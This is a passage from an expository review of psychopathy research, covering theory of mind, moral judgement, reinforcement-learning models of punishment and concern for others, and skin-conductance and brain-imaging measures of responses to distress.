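In samples from prisons, other forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the pooled correlation was −0.107 and not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −0.237 to 0.023, so the true correlation could be zero or about twice the estimate, and people with the most severe psychopathy may still have a deficit. The correlation in community samples was −0.170, which was not significantly different from that in the institutional samples. When Song and colleagues looked only at studies that used a clinical rating such as the PCL-R, the correlation was −0.123 and significant.

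Low statistical power could explain why so many earlier studies found nothing. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect being tested is real. For a correlation of −0.126, the median power of the 42 studies was about 22 per cent. For the same correlation, Blair's comparison of 25 offenders with 25 others had a power of about 23 per cent, and Richell's had about 19 per cent. A study would need about 388 participants to reach 80 per cent. Even with 204 prisoners, Flórez and colleagues had little more than an even chance of detecting a deficit of this size.

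The small studies can still rule out a large deficit. If two groups of 25 get the same average score, the margin of error is a little over half a standard deviation in either direction. That excludes a gap as wide as the one in schizophrenia, which is more than a full standard deviation, but not a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. The studies of 1996 and 2003 therefore supported the conclusion that psychopaths show no gross impairment in theory of mind, but not that their theory of mind is intact.

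Low power also explains most of the disagreement between reviews. Ismaili (2021) reviewed 24 studies of adults in a master's thesis, *A Systematic Review of Theory of Mind Abilities in Psychopathy*, without pooling their data, and concluded that theory of mind is largely intact. Anyone who reads small studies one at a time will find mostly null results, even if every sample has the same slight deficit.

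The reviews disagree more seriously about which traits matter. Song and colleagues found a slightly larger deficit for interpersonal and affective traits (−0.130) than for lifestyle and antisocial traits (−0.112). Ismaili instead found that people with an antisocial lifestyle performed worse, while manipulative and callous people performed as well as others or even better. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 300 adults whose results agree with Ismaili's. Antisocial traits were associated only with lower cognitive empathy, while callousness was associated with sharing others' feelings less and feeling less concern for them.

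That survey relied only on questionnaires, and people can badly misjudge their own insight. But the difference that Song and colleagues found is only 0.018, and their interpersonal and affective group included boldness, which some researchers do not count as psychopathy. This evidence doesn't show whether a manipulative person with no criminal habits understands other people's minds perfectly well or a little worse than average.

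People with psychopathic traits are known for manipulation, yet they are slightly worse than average at working out what others believe and want, which deception seems to require. Song and colleagues suggest that much psychopathic manipulation may be shallow, with flattery that strikes people as exaggerated or insincere, and they call for research on how often it succeeds. A swindler who sends the same loving message to 200 strangers needs only one of them to reply, and there is no reason for a case file to mention the 199 who saw through it.

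The pooled figure may also hide difficulties with particular emotions. *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (Deming, Dargis and colleagues, 2020) reports a brain-imaging result from 94 offenders that was specific to fear. If psychopathic people have particular trouble imagining fear, a test that combines many emotions into an overall score would understate it. Fear is the most important emotion to predict when deciding whether to threaten someone.

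A total score also does not show whether a person misses signs of what others feel, such as the host's annoyance at the dinner party, or sees too much, such as a secret grudge in an innocent remark. Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, gave 92 healthy adults the film test, which can distinguish these errors. Participants who scored higher on meanness made fewer errors of reading too much into other people's minds. This could mean that they are more accurate in that respect, or that they put less effort into speculating about other people.

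### Mind-reading without a request

All of these tests begin with a question about somebody's thoughts or feelings, so they can't show whether participants would have considered those thoughts or feelings unprompted. In 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested this in 106 prisoners, using a task in which the other person's point of view is irrelevant. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, from the same laboratory, describes the procedure.

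The participant looks at a picture of a room in which a human figure, the avatar, faces one of the walls. Suppose two dots are on the wall in front of the avatar and one is on the wall behind him. On some trials the participant has to say how many dots the avatar can see, which is two, and on others how many the participant can see, which is three.

Most people answer both questions more slowly than they would if all three dots were in front of the avatar. The participant's own view slows his answers about what the avatar sees, which psychologists call egocentric interference. The avatar's view also slows his answers about what he sees himself, although he could ignore the avatar completely, and this is called altercentric interference. If he needs 700 milliseconds to answer "three" in the example and 650 when the avatar also sees three dots, his altercentric interference is 50 milliseconds.

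Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores did as well as other prisoners when asked about the avatar's view, but the avatar slowed them down significantly less when they were asked about their own. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another person's perspective deliberately but do not do so automatically.

This result is hard to explain by laziness or low intelligence. On most tests, a participant who doesn't try looks impaired, but here the psychopathic prisoners were less distracted than the others, which is an advantage in the task.

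*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, suggests that someone who takes another's perspective only when it serves a goal can manipulate people without otherwise having to think about what he does to them. That would explain both the con man, who has to consider his victim's beliefs, and the casual bully, who can shove someone aside without doing so. Newman's theory of attention makes a similar prediction, since the avatar's view is irrelevant to the participant's task when he is counting his own dots. A prisoner who overlooks that view may be overlooking everything outside his current goal, including other minds.

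The main objection to the dot task is that it may not involve thinking about minds at all. People tend to look where a figure is facing. If the avatar draws a participant's attention to the wall with two dots, the participant will take slightly longer to notice the third, even without thinking about what the avatar sees. Callie Jones makes this point in *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, and cites an experiment in which replacing the avatar with an arrow, which has no point of view, slowed people down in a similar way.

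Other experiments support the objection. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) developed a more sensitive measure and found as much interference in non-social conditions as in social ones. Santos also co-authored the prison study. *Beyond avatars and arrows* reports interference from an invented figure with no features of a living agent. Drayton's finding may therefore mean that directional cues of every kind distract psychopathic prisoners less than other prisoners. Researchers could check this by giving prisoners the task with arrows as well as avatars. If psychopathic prisoners also ignore arrows better than other prisoners do, the effect has to do with attention in general.

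It is also doubtful that ordinary people take the avatar's perspective automatically. In the usual version of the test, questions about the avatar's view alternate with questions about the participant's own, which gives participants a reason to keep the avatar's view in mind. *Visual perspective-taking in complex natural scenes* describes a version with photographs of real people in which participants first answered only questions about their own view. The other person's view did not slow them down. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* draws the same conclusion from tests of adults, schoolchildren and children who had recently gained their sight. Perhaps the less psychopathic prisoners were slow because they were still thinking of a question from an earlier trial, and the more psychopathic ones were quicker to drop it. The two groups would still differ, but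 in how they switch between tasks.

Later research does little to settle this. In 2022 Weinstein and colleagues gave the dot task, the dinner-party film and the Triarchic questionnaire to 150 American adults from the general population. Song and colleagues included that study in their meta-analysis, but they excluded tasks that did not measure accuracy. Altercentric interference is measured mainly by speed, so their pooled result cannot confirm or refute Drayton's finding.

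Even a perfect version of the dot task would measure something far removed from cruelty. Nobody in the picture suffers, and a person who doesn't register how many dots someone else sees might still notice immediately that the other person is crying.

Meffert and colleagues came closer to this in the brain-imaging study of injured hands. They scanned psychopathic adults and a comparison group under three conditions: watching the clips, watching them with the instruction to imagine what the person was going through, and having something similar done to their own hand. In most people, some of the brain areas that respond to pain in their own hand also respond to the sight of someone else's pain. This overlap was weaker in the psychopathic participants than in the comparison group when they simply watched, but much like the comparison group's when the researchers asked them to imagine the other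 person's experience.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cautiously treats this as evidence that psychopathic people do not work out others' feelings unless instructed to. But the measure fits another interpretation at least as well, because a brain response that resembles one's own pain looks more like sharing a feeling than knowing about it. A psychopathic participant may have fully understood, while simply watching, that the hand hurt. The scan would then have shown that he felt little in response and could respond more when asked. Meffert's result would be evidence about affective empathy, and it would leave open whether psychopathic people use their knowledge of others' feelings spontaneously.

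The instruction may also direct the participant's attention to the pain or lead him to remember an injury of his own. Either could increase the overlap without his caring about the person in the clip. The study gave participants no opportunity to help or hurt anyone, so it cannot show whether the stronger brain response would change what a psychopathic person does.

Reports from daily life fit the idea that people with psychopathic traits can understand others' feelings but don't use this ability. In questionnaires about young people with callous-unemotional traits, parents and teachers rate their cognitive empathy as low, whereas the young people themselves report few problems or none. Both could be answering honestly if a boy understands how others feel when someone asks him but never takes it into account otherwise. But his teacher sees only his behaviour, so she can't tell whether he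 doesn't think about his classmates' feelings or thinks about them and ignores them.

In the joke example, this is the difference between a speaker who never thinks of the man and one who thinks of him but doesn't care. The review suggests teaching psychopathic people to look deliberately at faces and other social cues, in the hope that they will then take the information into account. A trial would also be a good test of the theory, since the training should make people kinder only if their problem is that they don't think of others' feelings.

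### Knowing that harm is wrong

A person may know that an act will hurt someone and still not judge it to be wrong. Blair's violence inhibition theory predicts that people with psychopathic traits will have trouble with this judgement, and that the trouble will show when they try to tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule against talking in class.

Blair's well-known 1995 confirmation rested on ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. The psychopathic men said that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but they tended to say the same of talking in class. This shows a failure to separate moral rules from conventional ones, though men who hope for release also have a reason to condemn everything on the list.

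*Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020) reviews later attempts to reproduce the result. Blair could not fully reproduce it in a second group of adults, reported in another paper the same year as the original, or in children in 1997. Later studies by other researchers found that psychopathic people can tell morality from convention. The idea that they can't has clearly persisted despite these findings. By May 2019, Google Scholar listed 1,723 citations of the original study and only 346 and 163 of Blair's two follow-ups.

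Aharoni and colleagues published one of those later studies in 2012, using a forced-choice version of the task. They told prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them and that the other half were wrong only because of a rule, then asked them to sort the acts into these two groups. Condemning everything no longer helps, because a prisoner who puts talking in class among the moral wrongs has one fewer place there for an act like hitting. Prisoners with higher total PCL-R scores sorted the acts about as well as the others.

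The forced choice removes one way to fake the answer, but a prisoner can still sort the list correctly by remembering what other people disapprove of, much as an atheist can say which acts a church regards as sins. A good score therefore shows that he knows society's moral rules, but not that he accepts them.

Other researchers have used moral dilemmas. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push someone in front of it. Most people find diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing someone, although both actions kill one person and save five. Many psychologists attribute the difference to an emotional reaction against harming someone with one's own hands, so one might expect people with weak emotions to treat the two cases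 alike.

In 2010 Cima and colleagues compared the moral judgements of 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside prison. The psychopathic offenders drew the same distinctions as everyone else. With only 14 of them, the study could have missed anything short of a large difference, so it proves little on its own. But in 2018 a meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of moral judgement and moral values, with 4,376 participants. It found subtle differences at most, and they were not robust. Psychopathic people evidently do not have a general inability to tell right from wrong.

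Larsen thinks that an emotional theory of psychopathy is compatible with these results. Many researchers assumed that such a theory implies an inability to make moral judgements, so they counted it against the theory when they found no inability. Larsen rejects that assumption. He starts from the philosopher Jesse Prinz's view that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to feel bad about it. Psychopathic people have weaker emotions than others, but not none. (People who lose all emotion through illness or injury also lose their motivation and hardly act at all, unlike psychopaths.) Someone who feels only mildly bad about murder still feels bad about it, so he can answer correctly that it is wrong. If he feels even less bad about jaywalking, he can also rank the two correctly. He would differ from other people only in how strongly he feels about them.

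A yes-or-no question about whether someone's hurt counts against an action doesn't measure how much it counts. In the formula for the joke, the man's hurt lowers the value of telling it by $w \times D$, where $w$ is the weight the speaker gives to the hurt and $D$ is the predicted hurt. With $D = 5$, a speaker whose weight is 1 subtracts 5, and a speaker whose weight is 0.1 subtracts 0.5. Both count the hurt as a reason against the joke, and both would say so if asked. The question can only identify someone whose weight is zero or negative, and even he could give the expected answer from memory.

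Asking people to rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10 may not fix this because, as Larsen notes, someone whose feelings are all weaker than normal may give the same relative answers as everyone else. Suppose murder arouses a feeling of 10 in most people and theft a feeling of 5, and in a psychopathic man each is a tenth as strong. He can't compare his feelings with other people's, so if he gives the top mark to the worst act he can think of, he will rate murder 10 and theft 5, just as they do.

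Larsen's proposed solution is to ask which wrongs should be illegal. He speculates that people want to forbid an act once their feeling about it passes some threshold. Putting blue ink in someone's shampoo is a nasty prank, but most people would not want a law against it. If the threshold is 3, most people in the example would forbid both murder and theft. A man with feelings half as strong as theirs would have a 5 for murder and a 2.5 for theft, so he would forbid only murder. But the man knows that theft is a crime, and he may say it should be illegal because it already is. The test would work better with unfamiliar cases, for which he has not learned an answer.

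If, as this defense of the theory holds, emotional shallowness predicts normal answers to nearly all the questions that researchers have asked, those answers no longer count against the theory, but they don't support it either. Larsen also restricts the argument to people whose emotions are weak in general. He doubts that a high PCL-R score reliably identifies them, so researchers would need a good way to find such people before they could test the theory.

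Some philosophers take the same evidence to show that psychopaths know what is wrong but are not moved by it, and conclude that moral beliefs can't consist of feelings. Prinz replies that psychopaths do not really hold the beliefs they profess. Cleckley had already compared them to colour-blind people, who can learn to call ripe tomatoes red without seeing what others see. More questionnaires will not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect psychopaths to give the right answers and disagree about whether doing so amounts to belief.

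Restraint depends more on how strongly a moral judgement affects a person's choice when it conflicts with something he wants. In all of these moral tests, participants lose nothing by condemning the harmful act and gain nothing by approving of it. Two men can therefore give identical answers even if one gives other people's distress a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.1. The difference appears only when they stand to gain from the harm.

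## Learning experiments with punishment and with outcomes for others

In a learning experiment, unlike in a questionnaire about right and wrong, participants face consequences for bad choices. Many of these experiments test passive avoidance, or learning not to repeat a punished action. The punishment is usually an electric shock or a loss of money or points, and it affects only the participant. The results therefore concern how well people with psychopathic traits protect themselves. They don't establish whether people who protect themselves badly also care less about others.

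### Learning to leave a bad option alone

In Lykken's 1957 maze-like learning task, participants had to find which of four levers would take them forward at each of 20 steps. One of the three wrong levers at each step gave a shock, but they only had to learn the route, not avoid the shocks. Offenders who fitted Cleckley's description of psychopathy learned the route about as well as other people but received more shocks. A poor memory would also have slowed their learning of the route, so Lykken could attribute the difference to a lack of fear.

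In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, prisoners learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to. In one version, they won money for responding to a "good" number and lost money for responding to a "bad" one. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding to a bad number or by ignoring a good one. Psychopathic prisoners responded to bad numbers more often than other prisoners only in the first version, when they could also win money. If they could not learn from punishment at all, they should have done badly in both. The result fits Newman's theory of attention, because someone focused on winning money may overlook signs that he should stop.

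In 2004, Blair and others varied the size of the punishment in a learning task with 19 psychopathic prisoners and a comparison group of 21. Eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each. Pressing a key won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for the other four. The psychopathic men learned about the winning numbers normally, but they pressed for the losing numbers more often than the comparison group. The comparison group made fewer of these errors when the loss was larger, while the psychopathic men made about as many at 2,000 points as at 1.

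A weaker reaction to all losses doesn't easily explain this flat pattern. If every loss felt a tenth as bad to the psychopathic men as to the others, losing 2,000 points would still feel far worse than losing 1, so they should have learned to avoid the larger loss sooner. Perhaps the amounts hardly registered with them, or they reacted to the amounts too weakly for a study of 19 men to detect.

A brain-imaging study, *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate* (2011), extended the work to adolescents.

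Fifteen of the adolescents had strong psychopathic traits and a diagnosis of conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder (persistent anger and defiance), and 15 were healthy. Each block of the task showed each of eight drawings once. Pressing a button won 100 points for four of them and lost 100 points for the other four. In the first block nobody could know which drawings were bad, and both groups pressed for most of them. Over the next seven blocks, healthy participants averaged about one press for a bad drawing every 20 blocks, and those with psychopathic traits averaged slightly more than one per block. But ten of those with psychopathic traits also had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and none of the healthy group did, so inattention may explain part of the gap.

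The scans from that study fit Blair's idea that people with psychopathic traits have trouble attaching value to things. Their orbitofrontal cortex and caudate, a deeper structure involved in learning from prediction errors, responded less than the healthy group's during the first block, when every outcome is a surprise. Their orbitofrontal response to wins was also weaker, but their response to losses was similar to the healthy group's. This pattern would not be expected if they had trouble only with punishment.

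Psychopathic adult prisoners also had some trouble with rewards. In *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) asked 21 psychopathic prisoners and 19 other prisoners to choose repeatedly between two pictures, each with a fixed value between −1,600 and 1,600 points. When both pictures lost points, the psychopathic men chose the worse one 22.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the other men. When both pictures won points, the figures were 13.3 and 8.4 per cent. The trouble with rewards favours Blair's broader theory over low-fear theories.

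Both groups in that study made more errors when the two values were close together, and the effect was about the same size in each. So the psychopathic men evidently registered the amounts, which is hard to reconcile with the flat pattern found in 2004. Errors with losses were related to both factors of the PCL-R, but impulsive and antisocial traits did not improve the prediction of these errors once interpersonal and affective traits were taken into account.

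De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013) reported the most important failure to replicate in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*. They gave the eight-number task to 45 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, 17 of whom were psychopathic, and to 21 men without a criminal record. The offenders pressed for losing numbers somewhat more often than the other men, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The psychopathic offenders did no worse than the other offenders. The size of the loss had no detectable effect on any group, even the men without a record, so the study did not reproduce the contrast that made the 2004 result striking.

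The contrast between the groups was smaller than in the 2006 study. The researchers counted men as psychopathic from a PCL-R score of 25, and this group averaged 28.3, below the usual cut-off of 30. The other offenders averaged 16.7, while the comparison prisoners in the 2006 study averaged 7.8. Still, the result raises the possibility that poor passive avoidance goes with persistent violence in general and not with psychopathy in particular. Memory may also play a part, because the eight-number task requires participants to remember what each number did, and the offenders were worse at repeating digits backwards.

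Difficulty withholding a response could also cause extra presses, but its link to psychopathy seems too weak to explain a gap as large as the one among the adolescents. Across 17 studies with 1,394 participants, psychopathy had a correlation of only −0.143 with performance on tasks that mainly test whether people can stop or withhold a response. This difficulty also cannot explain the errors in the 2006 study, where participants always had to choose something.

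### Slow learning and weak impact

To separate slow learning from a weak response to punishment, researchers fit a learning model to each participant's whole series of choices. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, used this rule:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \varepsilon\,(\rho\, r_t - Q_t)$$

This is the standard learning rule with one added parameter, $\rho$, for the subjective impact of the outcome, or how much a gain or loss matters to the participant. $Q$ is the expected value and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The outcome $r_t$ is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for neither.

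Suppose that pressing a key always brings a loss, so that $r = -1$, and that not pressing has a value of 0. In a simplified version of the model, the chance of pressing is

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Q}}$$

The participant starts with $Q = 0$, which gives a 0.5 chance of pressing. With $\rho = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first loss lowers $Q$ to −1.5, the second to −2.55 and the third to about −3.29, where the chance of pressing is 0.04. The table compares this participant with one who learns more slowly and one who feels the loss less.

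| Participant | After 1 punished press | After 3 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learning, strong impact (ε = 0.3, ρ = 5) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slow learning, strong impact (ε = 0.1, ρ = 5) | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fast learning, weak impact (ε = 0.3, ρ = 1.5) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

After one loss, the slow learner and the participant who feels little are almost equally likely to press. After ten, the slow learner is as likely to press as the first participant was after three. The chance that the participant who feels little will press never drops below 0.18, because his $Q$ cannot fall below −1.5 however often he loses. Doubling the loss would lower his long-run chance of pressing to about 0.05.

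The two are therefore hard to distinguish in short experiments. In the eight-number task, each number appears only ten times, so a participant who presses for a losing number half the time experiences the loss only five times.

The model also allows another reading of Newman and Kosson's result, in which a weak response to punishment shows up much more clearly when reward competes with it, even in a person whose attention works normally. Oba and colleagues include a bias towards pressing, which adds a fixed amount to the value of a press regardless of what the participant has learned. Suppose the prospect of winning money adds 2. In the long run, someone with a strong impact of 5 would still press for a bad number only 5 per cent of the time, but someone with a weak impact of 1.5 would do so 62 per cent of the time. Without the bias, they would press 1 and 18 per cent of the time.

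Oba and colleagues tested students rather than offenders. From 411 students, they selected 21 with strong primary psychopathic traits (callousness and manipulation) and 22 with weak ones. The students saw four abstract patterns 60 times each and had to learn whether to press a key for each pattern. Two patterns offered a chance to win 10 yen and two carried a risk of losing 10 yen. The right response gave the better outcome 80 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of errors.

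The two groups did differ in one learning rate. The best-fitting model had separate rates for gains, missed gains, losses and avoided losses. After an avoided loss, the rate was 0.330 in students with strong psychopathic traits and 0.494 in the others. After a loss, the rates were almost identical, at 0.160 and 0.154.

A person who avoids a loss learns that an action is safer than he expected. Suppose a student expects an action to be worth −2 and then loses nothing. The prediction error is +2, so at a learning rate of 0.494 he raises his estimate to about −1.01, and at 0.330 only to −1.34. The students with psychopathic traits were thus slower to learn that an action was safe, but no slower to learn that one was dangerous. Lykken's theory would have predicted the reverse.

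The finding is also fragile. In a second experiment, with 55 students, the researchers found no overall correlation between primary psychopathic traits and this learning rate. They found one only among students with weak impulsive traits, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047). Among anxious students, stronger primary traits were even associated with faster learning from actual losses. With so many combinations of traits and learning rates, a few such results could easily arise by chance. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* (2021) reports a low learning rate after avoided losses in people with more psychopathic traits and less anxiety, but calls this result preliminary.

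Oba and colleagues found no group difference in subjective impact, but this is weak evidence that people with psychopathic traits mind losses as much as anyone, because the best-fitting model had a single $\rho$ for gains and losses. A student who cared a great deal about winning 10 yen and hardly at all about losing 10 yen would not stand out clearly. The same parameter also reflects how consistently someone chooses the better option, so a low $\rho$ could mean indifference or carelessness.

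Losing 10 yen is also a mild punishment. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, by the journalist Eric Dolan (2025), describes an experiment by Dimana Atanassova and colleagues that used painful shocks. In the experiment, 108 adults from the general population repeatedly chose whether to stay with a familiar option or explore others. People with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, learned less from the shocks but learned well from rewards that suited their personal tastes. People with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, responded to the shocks but learned less from the personal rewards. Those with stronger antisocial traits expected the rules to change faster than they did. A total psychopathy score would blend these patterns, which may be one reason earlier studies disagree.

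There is another possibility, which is that a person learns something perfectly well and then makes little use of it. Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, tried to measure use separately from learning. In their task, 36 women chose between a blue and a green rectangle, guided by past results and by advice from a partner whose reliability changed over time. The model turned the learned probability $p$ that the advice was right into the probability the woman acted on:

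$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(p - 0.5)}}$$

If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, a woman with $\gamma = 10$ treats it as 88 per cent reliable, and one with $\gamma = 1$ treats it as 55 per cent reliable. Women who were less anxious and rated themselves better at manipulating others used the advice less.

However, the model assumed that all the women learned in the same, mathematically ideal way and differed only in how they used what they had learned. Under this assumption, a slow learner would look like someone who ignores what she knows. *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (2025) reports that people with more psychopathic traits learned less from social information, which suggests that at least some of the problem may be in the learning itself.

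### Not knowing, not minding and not acting

Researchers can also ask participants what they believe and how they feel while they learn. The answers help distinguish three reasons why someone may persist in a habit that has bad consequences. For example, a man whose jokes keep losing him friends may think they left because he moved house. He may know they left because of the jokes but not miss them. Or he may know this and miss them, but still keep making the jokes.

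Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, studied these possibilities with a computer game. Players clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 points. After a while, clicks on one planet sometimes attracted a pirate ship that stole some of the player's points, while clicks on the other attracted only harmless ships. After each round, the players rated how much they liked each thing in the game and how often they thought each planet led to an attack. Before the last round, the researchers told them which planet attracted the pirates and checked that they understood.

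In three experiments, 404 students fell into three groups based on their choices. The researchers called 104 of them "sensitive" because they learned from experience to avoid the dangerous planet. Another 191, the "unaware", avoided it only after they had the explanation. The remaining 109, the "compulsive", still clicked on it often after the explanation. All three groups disliked the attacks about equally, and all came to dislike the pirate ship, but most students had not worked out that their own clicks brought the ship.

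Players found it especially hard to learn from rare punishment, even when it was severe. In one experiment, some players had a 10 per cent chance of attracting a ship with each click and lost 40 per cent of their points in an attack. Others had a 40 per cent chance and lost 10 per cent. Clicking on the dangerous planet was equally bad on average in both conditions, but players avoided it more when the attacks were frequent and mild. Crime is often punished rarely but severely, so a prisoner's record of repeated offences does not by itself show that he is indifferent to punishment.

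In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) found the same groups among 267 people from 24 countries, with 70 sensitive, 126 unaware and 71 compulsive players. Most of the 128 who played again six months later fell into the same group. The researchers also asked players which strategy would have won the most points. The compulsive players generally recommended what they had just done, so they were not struggling to break a habit.

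Even after the explanation, the compulsive players still blamed the safe planet for some of the attacks, so their understanding of the danger was incomplete. But when their beliefs and their liking for the planets did change, their choices changed less than other players' did. Their knowledge seems to have had too little influence on their plans, whereas someone with poor impulse control would make a good plan and fail to follow it.

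De Brito and colleagues found something similar in violent offenders. In a gambling task, participants saw ten red and blue boxes and guessed which colour hid a token, so they could always see the odds. The offenders took longer to decide than men without a criminal record, yet chose the less likely colour more often. Slow learning cannot explain these choices, because the task required no trial and error. Here too, psychopathic offenders did no worse than the other offenders.

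Neither study of the planet game selected people for psychopathy or measured it. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the students who took part in 2023 for failing attention checks or answering too fast or too slowly, which may have removed some of the most impulsive people. So the studies show that ordinary people can fail to avoid punishment in more than one way, but not which way is typical of psychopathy.

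Psychopathic prisoners could play the same game. If they do not notice what their actions lead to, the explanation should make them avoid the dangerous planet. If they do not mind the losses, the explanation should help little, and they should rate the attacks as less unpleasant. The ratings would need careful interpretation, though, because a man whose feelings are all weak may still rate the worst thing in the game at the bottom of the scale. Larsen raised this difficulty about ratings of moral wrongs.

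### Learning what happens to someone else

None of these tasks involves harm to another person. Someone may respond to losing points but not to another person's suffering, or the reverse. A reckless gambler may not learn from his losses but still be distressed when a child cries, while an embezzler may carefully avoid risks to himself and feel nothing for the pensioners he ruins. An artificial agent could resemble the embezzler if its reward function penalised its own losses but included nothing about anyone else's.

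When the outcome in the learning rule happens to another person, $\rho$ plays the same role as the weight $w$ in the joke example. A participant might have a $\rho$ of 5 for his own losses and 0.5 for someone else's, and ordinary passive avoidance tests would measure only the $\rho$ for his own losses.

*Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues, 2021) compared learning for oneself with learning for another person, using rewards instead of punishments. The 152 participants were either 18 to 36 or 60 to 80 years old. Each first exchanged waves with a stranger on the other side of a door, and both wore gloves to hide their age and identity. The participant then learned which of two symbols was more likely to win points. The points became money for the participant in some blocks, money for the stranger in others, and money for nobody in the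 rest. Participants had no reputation to protect, because the stranger would never know who had made the choices.

The screen showed every outcome, so participants did not have to guess how the stranger was doing. The best-fitting model had a separate learning rate for each recipient, and in this task a higher rate meant better choices. Young adults learned faster for themselves than for the stranger. Older adults learned more slowly than young adults when learning for themselves, but about as fast as young adults when learning for the stranger.

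Among the older adults, people with stronger affective and interpersonal psychopathic traits learned more slowly when the stranger stood to gain (correlation −0.33). These traits were not significantly related to how fast people learned when they themselves or nobody stood to gain, so the result does not reflect slow learning in general. One would expect this pattern from people who give little weight to others.

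Among the young adults, the correlation was 0.21 in the opposite direction and not significant, and the difference between the age groups was significant. The study therefore does not show that psychopathic traits go with slower learning for others in general. The young adults learned no faster for the stranger than for nobody, so few of them may have cared much about the stranger. If so, psychopathic traits had little concern to reduce. But the study did not test this explanation, and its one clear correlation relies on a questionnaire given to people whose psychopathic traits were mostly mild.

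Winning money for a stranger also differs greatly from sparing him pain. Someone may not bother to earn a stranger a few pounds but still recoil from hurting him. Researchers could test restraint by paying participants a small amount for every button press and having each participant learn which buttons shock them and which shock another person. Blair's broader theory predicts that people with psychopathic traits would be slow to stop pressing either kind of button, because it treats another person's distress as another kind of punishment. His earlier theory of violence inhibition predicts this slowness only for the buttons that shock the other person. Low-fear theories predict it for the buttons that shock the participant and make no clear prediction about the others.

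## Bodily and brain measures of the response to distress

The common claim that psychopathic people do not respond to distress draws heavily on bodily and brain measures. Since 2021, several reviews have argued that most of the tests behind such claims found no difference between psychopathic people and others. These measures seem to show how much an outcome matters to a person more directly than choices in a learning task, which also depend on memory, attention and the person's other wishes. For example, if a man's palms stay dry while he looks at a picture of a crying child, the child's distress may matter little to him.

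### What the instruments measure

Skin conductance, which rises with sweat, indicates arousal but does not show whether the arousal is pleasant. A horror film can produce the same rise in someone who loves it and someone who hates it.

The startle response comes closer to showing whether a feeling is unpleasant, because unpleasant pictures normally strengthen the blink at a noise. Offenders with very high Factor 1 scores lack this effect. However, the pictures often include aimed guns as well as injured people, so the result may reflect a weak response to danger rather than to other people's distress.

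Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes when nerve cells in a region become more active. The signal has no meaningful zero, so researchers subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another. Suppose a region's signal is 102 while a man looks at injured hands and 100 while he looks at unharmed ones. His response to injury is 2. Another man with signals of 102 and 101 has a response of 1, although his signal while looking at injured hands was just as high.

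Empathy researchers look mainly at the anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, and the cingulate cortex, a strip along its inner surface. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (van Dongen, 2020) describes experiments in which parts of both regions became active when people felt a painful stimulus and when they watched someone else receive one.

None of these instruments measures the weight that a person gives to someone else's distress. If one man sweats half as much as another at the picture of the crying child, he may care less about the child, or he may have looked away sooner or thought the child less upset. He also makes no decision that the child's distress could affect. To test whether the response is related to weight, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They could record participants' skin responses to a stranger's pain, then offer them money to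 let the stranger receive another shock. If people with weaker responses agreed for smaller sums, that would be some evidence that the skin response is related to how reluctant people are to let others be hurt.

### Sweating at the sight of distress

*The psychopathic individual* (Blair et al., 1997) reports an experiment in which 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners viewed slides that showed signs of distress, were threatening or were neutral. The psychopathic men had weaker skin responses to the distress slides, but the two groups did not differ on the others. Blair's violence inhibition theory predicts this pattern, whereas low-fear theories predict a weak response to the threatening slides as well.

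The evidence that the psychopathic men responded less to distress is stronger than the evidence that they responded normally to threats. With two groups of 18, the difference between them has a margin of error of about two thirds of a standard deviation in either direction, so the psychopathic men could have had a moderately weaker response to threats that the study did not detect. The experiment therefore cannot show that the problem is specific to distress.

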